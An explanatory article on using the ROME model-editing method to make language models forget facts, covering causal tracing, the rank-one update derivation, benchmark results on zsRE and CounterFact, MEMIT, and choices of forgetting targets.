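# Unlearning by model editing with ROME, and why it needs full weight access

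## What does it mean for a language model to forget a fact?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose specific information, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted text, a recipe for a toxin or a single fact. Model editing, a related field also called knowledge editing, instead changes what a trained model outputs about chosen facts without retraining it. One of its best-known methods is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to change one fact by rewriting one matrix inside the model. Other researchers later used ROME to make models forget.

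In an example from Meng and colleagues, a GPT model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" reliably continues with "Seattle". They write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To make the model forget this fact, we need to know what would have to change and how we could tell that it had.

### From text to a next word

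A GPT-style model takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model produces a whole paragraph by repeating this step, adding one token each time.

The architecture behind this is the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Meng and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

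$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer"). Attention carries information between positions, computing its contribution for a token only from the hidden states of that token and the ones before it. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities. In the Space Needle prompt the final token is "of", so its hidden state can make Seattle more likely only if attention has carried information there from the words "Space Needle".

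The MLP layer deserves a closer look, because it is the part that ROME edits. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,u), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

The input $u$ is the normalised sum of the token's hidden state from the previous layer and this layer's attention output. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands $u$, typically to four times its length, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Then $\sigma$ suppresses the negative entries to give $k$, and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, brings $k$ back to the original length.

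The numbers in matrices like these are the model's weights. GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues used for much of their work, has 1.5 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs, but the model computes its hidden states afresh for each text. Changing a hidden state affects only one run, so a lasting deletion requires changing the weights, which affects every later run.

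### Why there is no record to delete

A database might store the location of the Space Needle in a row, and if you delete that row, the next query returns nothing. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) contrasts knowledge bases, which store facts explicitly, with neural networks, which hold them implicitly across many weights and components. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point to policymakers. Nobody can cleanly pick out one piece of information in the weights and remove it.

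The formula for the MLP layer shows part of the reason. Multiplying $W_{proj}$ by the expanded vector adds up the columns of $W_{proj}$, each scaled by one entry of that vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets this as a kind of memory. It conjectures that each "key" in the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching "value" in the second matrix represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

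This layer works somewhat like a database, and ROME grew out of a version of that idea. Unlike a database lookup, which returns one row, the layer returns a blend of all the values whose keys responded. The push towards "Seattle" may come from many columns in several layers, and any of those columns may also respond to very different texts. Setting them to zero would probably damage other facts too. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning methods, gives this entanglement as one of the main reasons why unlearning is hard.

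Researchers disagree about how entangled a single fact is. Meng and colleagues interpret their experiments as evidence that factual associations correspond to localised computations that one can edit directly. Shankar and colleagues claim only that facts are "partially localized".

A language model also differs from a database in that it can't return an empty result. Its probabilities for the next token always sum to one, so, as Shankar and colleagues point out, making "Seattle" less likely must make other tokens more likely. After "the city of", an altered model will still produce something, perhaps "Portland", "Paris", or the start of an apology for not knowing. So whoever asks for the fact to be removed must either choose what replaces it or leave that to chance.

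### Two requests under one name

People use "unlearning" for two requests. One is to remove the influence of particular training data. For example, a travel publisher might find its articles in a model's training data and want the model to be as it would have been without them. The articles are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The usual standard is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. If the model after unlearning is practically indistinguishable from the retrained one, the publisher has what it asked for. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should refer only to this request.

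The other request is to remove a fact from the model, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, or at least to prevent the model from outputting it. This request doesn't come with a list of documents, and it applies regardless of which training data contained the fact.

Each request can succeed while the other fails. If a developer removes the publisher's articles and retrains, the new model will almost certainly still complete the sentence with "Seattle", because many other pages mention it. Yoon and colleagues consider this correct, because a properly unlearned model should still answer if the information is also in the retain set. Even removing every mention would not guarantee that the model stops producing the information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. After a developer removes all the training data that contains it, the retrained model may still generate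 the number from what it learned about phone numbers in general.

Conversely, a model can stop stating a fact while still being fully influenced by the data that taught it the fact. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces taken from another company's model without permission, and then has to unlearn them. The developer could make the model refuse every question in that dataset, and the model would pass a test made up of only those questions. Yet the traces might still help it solve other hard problems that a model retrained without them might not solve.

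It can also be unclear which statements a request to forget a fact covers. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France". Similarly, a request to forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle might or might not cover the statement that it is in the state of Washington. The training data doesn't settle this, so somebody has to choose a policy. Representing the fact as a triple is a narrow choice, which is convenient for an editing method but may cover less than the person making the request had in mind.

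The request about data has a clearer standard, which is to retrain the model without that data. Retraining discards all the earlier training effort, and for today's largest models it is often prohibitively expensive. Researchers like to call it the "gold standard", as Bogen and colleagues note, deliberately keeping the quotation marks. Retraining deals only with information that somebody can find in the training data and remove, and when the target is loosely defined, it is hard to tell which documents to remove.

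Researchers now use the vocabulary of the first request for the second as well. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ROME and several other editing methods as tools for forgetting. For knowledge that a model had acquired in its original training, their forget set was 40 items from a collection of 217 question-answer pairs about authors and the wider world. The model should lose the answers to these questions, but nobody claims that the pairs are the documents it learned from. Li and colleagues define success as any output other than the true answer on those questions and unchanged behaviour elsewhere. Ideally, they add, the result should also approximate retraining without the forgotten data. For a famous fact, those two goals agree only if the forget set includes every text from which a model could learn the fact, and 40 question-answer pairs include far too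 little for that.

In work on editing, "forget set" has to mean, more loosely, the items that a model should lose, and "retain set" the items that it should keep. ROME can directly address only requests to forget a fact, not requests to forget a training document, because its input is just a triple and a replacement object.

### What editing was made for

Researchers developed model editing to correct mistakes, not to make models forget facts. De Cao and colleagues give the example of a question-answering model that named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia; their method changed the answer to "Windhoek". *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also addresses outdated facts. A model trained in 2019 might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson when a user asks for the British prime minister. Retraining a large model to correct one fact would take far too much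 computation. Training it a little further on just the corrected example takes much less, but Mitchell and colleagues report that the model then tends to overfit, learning the example too narrowly while its other answers get worse.

They therefore required an edit to be reliable, general and local. After a reliable edit, the model gives the new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" If the edit is general, the model also gives that answer to "Who is the UK PM?" If it is local, the model's answer to an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for, stays the same.

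*MQuAKE* (2023), a paper on testing edits, writes an edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where o is the old object and o\* the new one. It summarizes earlier evaluations as checks on whether the model recalls the updated fact and leaves unrelated facts alone. Neither check tests whether traces of the old object remain once the model outputs the new one. That is sensible for an update, where it hardly matters if some trace of Theresa May survives in the weights as long as users get the right name, but the purpose of a deletion is to remove that trace.

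*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) explains why people who wanted to delete information from models took up editing. The predominant way to keep sensitive information out of a model's answers was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Patil and colleagues objected that a model trained this way may still hold the information and merely decline to give it. Existing unlearning methods did not suit their purpose either, because they mostly tried to undo the influence of a particular training example. With a leaked home address, the problem is the output, and the question that elicits it may be harmless. Editing methods already changed particular outputs for particular inputs by changing the weights, with fairly little damage to the rest of the model.

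Editing also suited unlearning because it needs neither the training data nor a retraining run. Li and colleagues count its light weight and efficiency among its merits. They treat forgetting as a special case of editing, in which the new answer is empty. For a language model, the closest equivalent to an empty answer is a sentence such as "I don't know". This reduction is neat, but it assumes that replacing an answer is the same as removing it.

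### What an observer can see

It is hard to check from outside whether they are equivalent, and how hard depends on a person's access to the model. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Customers who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually have this kind of access.

Full weight access is the ability to run the model, read its hidden states, compute gradients through it and overwrite its weights. Gradients are numbers that show how a small change at any point inside the model would change the output. The developer has full weight access, and so does anyone who downloads a model whose weights the developer has published.

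*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" for full access and describes many intermediate levels between it and black-box access. Patil and colleagues also use "white-box", for an attacker who has the weights and can therefore run the model and read its hidden states, but does not need to change anything.

Suppose an editor has changed a model's weights so that it no longer places the Space Needle in Seattle. A customer asks for the location and gets "Paris", or a polite statement of ignorance. Either output could mean that nobody can recover "Seattle" from the weights by any means, or that the weights still encode it and the edit only keeps it from reaching the output on this prompt.

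Patil and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about what, if anything, a model truly "knows". Whatever the answer, a person whose address was in the training data has reason to care if a stranger with the right tools can still extract it. Shankar and colleagues say it is unresolved for unlearning methods in general whether a model that no longer gives an answer has actually lost it, and the same question applies to ROME.

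## How does ROME change a fact stored in a model?

ROME edits only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Meng and colleagues first used an experiment they call causal tracing to find which layer to change and at which word of the text the change should take effect. The edit itself is a fairly short linear algebra calculation.

### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing runs one prompt through the model three times. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

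The clean run is an ordinary one. The experimenter saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "Seattle" at the end.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors, so the input now contains little information about which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

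The restored run starts with the same noisy vectors, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one token and layer with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried enough information about the Space Needle to bring back the answer.

Write $P$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ for its probability when the experimenter restores hidden state $h$. Then the total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are

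$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one hidden state raises it again. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of the hidden states that matter for the answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state could recover almost half of it. The peak was 8.7 points, at layer 15 and at the last token of the subject, which here is the final piece of "Needle". (Their appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for the same spot, which would be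 a gain of only about 6.5 points. The two figures don't fit together, though either would be a large share of 18.6.)

Hidden states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected. The new finding was the strong effect in the middle layers, several words before the model outputs a city.

The experimenters next restored the contributions of attention and of the MLP layers separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect then peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

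The researchers also restored a hidden state at the subject's last token while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then did little to recover the correct answer, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. The answer therefore appears to depend on how the middle MLP layers process the subject's vector.

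From these results, Meng and colleagues propose that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a vector that encodes the subject and add vectors that encode what the model has learned about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. ROME relies on this conjecture because it edits only one MLP layer, while the tracing evidence comes from groups of ten.

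Some individual facts didn't fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". The general pattern still held when the experimenters also corrupted the token after the subject, and they found similar traces in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). With much weaker noise, the total effect was too small to trace anything.

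Causal tracing measures what passes through a model's hidden states during a run, and researchers dispute whether it also shows where the weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues tested their view that it does by changing the weights at the location they had identified.

### A matrix as a memory

ROME changes the matrix $W_{proj}$, written $W$ here, in one MLP layer. The layer's output is $m = Wk$, where $k$ is the input to $W$. In GPT-2 XL, $k$ has 6,400 entries and $m$ has 1,600, so $W$ contains about 10 million weights, less than 1% of the model's total.

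In the view of MLP layers as key-value memories described earlier, each column of this matrix is a separate small memory. ROME instead treats the matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which the whole vector $k$ is a key and the whole vector $m$ is its value. A matrix $W$ stores a set of pairs $(k_1, v_1), (k_2, v_2), \dots$ if $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for all of them. With more keys than columns, $W$ generally can't match every value exactly, so the best $W$ is the one with the smallest total squared error.

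On this view, a fact about the Space Needle is one such pair. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs the key $k_*$ that represents the Space Needle, a value $v_*$ that makes later layers produce "Paris", and a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ and maps all other keys as closely as possible to the values $W$ gave them.

### Choosing the key

The key is the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token. Its exact entries depend on whatever text comes before the subject, so ROME averages over several short texts that end in the subject:

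$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is a random prefix that the model generated, and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector that the chosen layer computes at the last token. Meng and colleagues used ten prefixes of five tokens and ten of ten tokens. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's overall benchmark score from 89.2 to 86.1, and adding more or longer ones made hardly any difference.

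The relation doesn't appear in this formula. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the words that follow "Space Needle" can't affect the hidden state at its last token. The key is therefore the same whether the text goes on to mention the tower's location, its architect or its height. ROME changes what the layer returns for the Space Needle in all these cases, so the new value must change the answer about location while leaving the others intact.

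Because the key comes from the subject, the edit also works in only one direction. The prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" uses Seattle as the subject, which produces a different key. Meng and colleagues say that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

### Choosing the value

ROME finds the value by gradient descent, without touching the weights. It replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, looks at what the model then predicts, and adjusts $z$ to reduce this loss:

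$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \; + \; D_{KL}\left(P_z[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[x \mid p']\right)$$

$P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ substituted in, and $P$ is the original model's probability. ROME uses the vector with the lowest loss as $v_*$.

The first term is small when the model gives the edit target $o^*$, here "Paris", a high probability after every version of the prompt $p$. The prompt is "The Space Needle is located in the city of", again with random prefixes.

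The second term uses a prompt $p'$ of the form "Space Needle is a". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P_z \| P) = \sum_x P_z(x)\log\frac{P_z(x)}{P(x)}$, measures how far the new predictions for the next token differ from the old ones, and is zero when they are identical. This term is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower when the edit changes its city. Meng and colleagues call the failure it guards against "essence drift". For example, after constrained fine-tuning moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. Essence drift can also occur with ROME. When they used it to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one generated text described the game as "a standard for Microsoft Office".

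The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss falls to 0.05. If the second term were zero at that point, "Paris" would have a probability of about 95%.

The loss doesn't include the old object, "Seattle". Its probability falls only because "Paris" takes nearly all the probability. The loss also covers only two kinds of prompt about the Space Needle, so the model's answers about its architect or height stay right only to the extent that preserving the predictions after "Space Needle is a" preserves them as well.

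### Writing the pair into the matrix

The last step is to find $\hat{W}$. Suppose training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit of some old keys, the columns of a matrix $K$, to their values, the columns of $V$. Then $W$ satisfies the normal equation

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The new matrix should solve the same least-squares problem, with the extra condition that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

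The standard way to handle such a condition is a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$. We look for the point where the derivative of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|_F^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

with respect to $\hat{W}$ is zero, which gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the normal equation removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse yields

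$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

To find $\Lambda$, multiply both sides by $k_*$ and use the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value we want and the value the old matrix returns. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to close that gap exactly.

The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is a column vector times a row vector. In GPT-2 XL, the column's 1,600 numbers and the row's 6,400 determine the change to all 10 million entries of $W$. For any key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$. The change is therefore always along $\Lambda$, and its size depends on how much $k$ resembles the Space Needle's key $k_*$, after $C^{-1}$ adjusts for which directions are common among keys.

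The old keys $K$ and values $V$ that training stored in $W$ are unknown, but the update formula no longer contains $V$ and uses $K$ only through $C$, which can be estimated. Meng and colleagues do this once, by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys from all kinds of tokens, not just names, and they reuse the result for every edit. Each edit of GPT-2 XL then takes about two seconds on one graphics card, but it requires the ability to read and overwrite the model's internals.

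The assumption that training left $W$ at a least-squares optimum is a strong one, but the formula doesn't need it. As Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, the same update follows if one simply asks for the smallest change in the outputs for old keys:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \|\hat{W}K - WK\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

ROME minimises the change to one layer's output, summed over the keys in the Wikipedia sample. Keys that are rare in Wikipedia add little to that sum, so ROME does little to protect the layer's output for them.

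### A worked example with a 2×2 matrix

Suppose the keys and values have only two entries each, and the layer simply returns its input:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 3\end{pmatrix}$$

We would get this $C$ if the key $(1,0)$ had occurred four times in the sample and the key $(0,1)$ once. The old matrix maps $k_*$ to $(1,1)$, and we want $(1,3)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$.

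Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. Dividing the gap by this number gives $\Lambda = (0, 1.6)$. The update is therefore

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

As required, $\hat{W}k_* = (1, 0.4 + 2.6) = (1,3)$. The edit also changes the outputs for the old keys. The common key $(1,0)$ now maps to $(1, 0.4)$, an error of 0.4, and the rare key $(0,1)$ maps to $(0, 2.6)$, an error of 1.6. Counting the common key four times, the total squared error is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$.

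If we replace $C$ with the identity matrix, which ignores how common the keys are, the update adds 1 to both entries of the bottom row. The matrix still returns $(1,3)$ for $k_*$, but the outputs for both old keys are off by 1, and the weighted squared error is $4 \times 1 + 1 = 5$. Using $C$ shifts error onto keys that seldom occur.

Some keys escape altogether. The key $(4,-1)$ has a product of zero with $(0.25, 1)$, so both matrices return the same output for it.

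The edit is also easy to undo. Anyone who has kept the two vectors can subtract the added matrix from $\hat{W}$ to restore $W$ exactly, and anyone who has kept a copy of $W$ can put it back. Undoing the edit may not require either of these. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that uses only the edited weights, and reports that it restores a model's original outputs with high accuracy.

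### Testing the edit on zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on two datasets by editing layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which is roughly at the centre of the MLP effect in the traces.

The first, zsRE (for "zero-shot relation extraction"), is an older question-answering dataset. The ROME evaluation used 10,000 of its records, each with a fact to insert, a paraphrase of the question about that fact, and an unrelated fact. Efficacy is how often the edited model's top answer to the original question is the new object, and the paraphrase score is how often this happens with the reworded question. Specificity is the model's accuracy on the unrelated fact.

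The researchers built the second dataset, CounterFact, because zsRE seemed too easy. Each of its 21,919 records inserts a falsehood, so in most cases the model initially rates the new object as less likely than the true one. One record changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football linebacker, to goaltender. It includes two paraphrases, which open with an irrelevant sentence and then return to Snow's position, and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other players who are linebackers. These prompts are a much stricter test than random facts because the other players' keys are likely to resemble Snow's.

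CounterFact also scores answers differently. An edit counts as effective if the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one, so a perfect efficacy score doesn't guarantee that the new object is the model's top answer. Specificity is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL as percentages. "Constrained" fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change. KE, by De Cao and colleagues, and MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, each train a second network to predict the weight changes.

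| Method | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KE | 65.5 | 61.4 | 24.9 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
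| MEND | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME did well on zsRE but did not stand out. It scored 88.1% on paraphrases, while a version of MEND trained on zsRE reached 99.3%. *See the Unseen* (2024), a paper that set out to improve ROME, reran it on zsRE and got almost the same figures. The specificity scores are not very informative, because GPT-2 XL answers only about a quarter of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and an edit about one subject rarely affects a fact drawn at random.

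The differences between the methods are much clearer on CounterFact. Plain fine-tuning inserted every fact but spoiled the answers for many neighbouring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning mostly avoided this but failed on half of the paraphrases. ROME lost only 2.7 points of specificity compared with the unedited model, and its edits carried over to 96.4% of paraphrases. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for paraphrases and 78.9% for specificity, compared with 83.0% specificity for the unedited model.

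On the original prompts, the new object's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's, so the model gave nearly all its probability to new answers such as "goaltender". On paraphrases, the average gap was 62.7 points. The new object was still more likely than the old one on average, but much more probability remained for other answers.

Meng and colleagues also repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, consistent with the traces. On the project's website, they contrast this with an edit to attention near the end of the prompt, after which the model repeated the new statement fairly well but failed on paraphrases. They describe this as the difference between "knowing" a fact and "saying" it. After an edit that has Pierre Curie working in medicine, for example, the model falsely credits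 him with inventing the first vaccine, but still places the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it did before the edit. The researchers warn that an edited model will fill in plausible details with no basis in evidence.

Human readers found problems that the scores missed. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, across 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), raters scored ROME's passages below the unedited model's on almost everything except consistency with the edit and staying on topic.

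An edit with a good neighbourhood score can still do damage elsewhere. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, and its hidden states came to mirror the rings. A single ROME edit could distort the hidden states of entities it wasn't meant to affect, and the distortion grew with the distance between the old object and the new one. The update formula doesn't prevent this, because it limits the average change in one layer's output but not the effect of that change on later layers.

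### A mismatch between the formula and the code

The software that Meng and colleagues released doesn't quite implement their formula. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code mixes it with $k_o$, the key for the plain prompt without a prefix:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

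Here $\Delta$ is the matrix that the code adds to $W$. The denominator is always positive if the key is the same in both places, but it can come close to zero if the keys differ, which makes the update enormous. Certain single ROME edits were known to wreck a model, which had made long series of edits collapse. Gupta and colleagues traced this fault to the mismatched keys, and the sudden collapses disappeared when they used the averaged key everywhere.

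The repair can make an edit fail on prompts without a random prefix, which are the kind users usually write. For some subjects, the key from the plain prompt is far from the average key, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that the corrected edit often fails on the plain prompt in these cases. Putting one of the random prefixes from the editing step in front of the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% on GPT-2 XL, but the edits still worked on paraphrases of the same facts only 16.88% of the time. The matrix returns the new value for the key that the editor chose, so a prompt that produces a sufficiently different key may not retrieve that value.

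The mismatch hardly affects the benchmark results. Gupta and colleagues measured an overall score of 89.35 with the original code and 89.18 with the corrected version across 5,000 separate CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL. On GPT-J, the correction raised the score from 89.32 to 92.22.

### Many facts at once with MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT inserts thousands of facts at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats it as the representative of methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

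MEMIT replaces ROME's strict condition with a compromise. Put the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$, and let $R$ contain the gap between the wanted and the current output for each of them. The update to one layer is then

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ is $C$ multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. This formula minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together, so it may not fit any new pair exactly. In the 2×2 example, with $C_0 = C$, it would move the output for $k_*$ from $(1,1)$ to about $(1, 2.1)$, short of the $(1,3)$ that ROME enforces, but it would change the outputs for the old keys by only 0.22 and 0.89.

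MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range in which freezing the MLP layers made the largest difference to the traces. For each fact $i$, gradient descent first finds $z_i$, the hidden state that layer 8 should hold at the subject's last token for the model to predict the new object. The difference between $z_i$ and the current hidden state $h_i^L$ is what the six layers have to supply between them. Layer $l$ receives the share

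$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

where $L$ is the last layer in the range. Layer 3 thus takes on a sixth of the difference. Because changing it alters the input to every layer above, MEMIT runs the model again, collects new keys and measures what is still missing. Layer 4 then takes on a fifth of the remainder, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 takes on all that is left. If every layer delivered its share in full, each would contribute an equal sixth. Since the hidden state is a running sum of what the layers add, the small contributions accumulate, and no single matrix has to change very much.

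MEMIT has no clear advantage over ROME for small numbers of edits. Meng and colleagues found that ROME performed well on GPT-J up to about ten edits, and that its edits were more robust to rewording than MEMIT's, probably because of the strict condition. By 32 edits, ROME had begun to deteriorate. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for paraphrases and 73.7% for specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, which is the score expected from choosing randomly between the two objects.

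ROME and MEMIT differ largely in how many edits they make at once and how many layers they use. When Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli restricted both to a single fact and a single layer, using the corrected ROME, the two performed almost identically on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama-2 7B, ROME did better on paraphrases, scoring 96.7% to MEMIT's 91.7%. They also derived a version of ROME that keeps its strict condition for a whole batch of facts, and it handled up to 10,000 edits about as well as MEMIT. Spreading the edits over several layers helped only for large batches, beyond about 1,000 facts for GPT-2 XL and 4,000 for GPT-J.

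## How is an edit made into forgetting?

To make a model forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle, an editor using ROME must give the search for the value $v_*$ a target other than a new city. This changes only the first term of ROME's value loss. The second term, the key and the update formula can stay the same.

### Four choices of target

Patil and colleagues ran ROME with an empty response, a false answer (which they call error injection), and fact erasure, which lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying a new one. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, added an avoidant answer, which mentions the topic but withholds the information. The table shows the first term of the loss for each choice, omitting the average over random prefixes.

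| Target | First term of the loss | Intended output |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | $-\log P_z[\text{dummy} \mid p]$ | "dummy" (or "I don't know") |
| False answer | $-\log P_z[\text{Paris} \mid p]$ | "Paris" |
| Fact erasure | $P_z[\text{Seattle} \mid p]$ | Anything except "Seattle" |
| Avoidant answer | $-\log P_z[a \mid p]$, where $a$ is a whole sentence | "I have no information on the Space Needle, but the Eiffel Tower is in Paris." |

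Inserting a false answer is ROME's ordinary use, but it gives the user a falsehood that looks like any other answer. Patil and colleagues tested it for comparison but consider it unusable in practice, because nobody wants a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions. For example, a convincing false home address could send a stranger to someone else's home.

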